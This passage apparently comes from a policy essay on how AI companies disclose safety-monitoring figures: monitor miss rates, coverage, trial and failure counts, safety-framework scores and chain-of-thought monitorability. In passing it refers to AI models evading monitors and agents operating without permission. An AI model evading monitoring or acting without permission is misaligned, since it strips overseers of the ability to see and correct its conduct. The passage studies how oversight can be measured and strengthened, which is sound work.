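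The share of harmful behaviour that monitoring misses is the measure closest to what the rival hypotheses disagree about. To interpret it, a reader would also need to know how capable the monitor and the monitored model were. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a company that had closed the capability gap between the two from one where greater capability had helped oversight more than evasion. None of the five disclosures covers how long incidents go unnoticed or who finds them.

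The overall miss rate also depends on coverage, the share of a company's activity that is monitored. If a monitor covers only 80% of activity and misses 5% of the harmful behaviour within it, the overall miss rate is about 24%. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of their recommendations, but monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to check it from inside the company. Those evaluators would also test whether monitors would detect an agent operating without permission, and whether the monitors can be trusted.

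Kaur asks developers who report clean test results to publish the number of independent trials, the number of failures, and how often the same procedure works on a model with a known problem. In nine public documents, Kaur found only one measure with exact counts of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. If Anthropic counted every prompt with at least one harmful response, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

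Even with better figures, readers would need a standard to judge them by, and the companies' safety frameworks mostly lack one. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, so at least some improvement is feasible.

Disclosure might also change what companies do. Davies and Bearman hope it would make declining monitorability bad for a company's reputation, and reassure each company that its competitors are making the same sacrifices to prevent that decline. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds that governments should develop ways to verify what companies report. But Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway, so reputation alone may not be enough.
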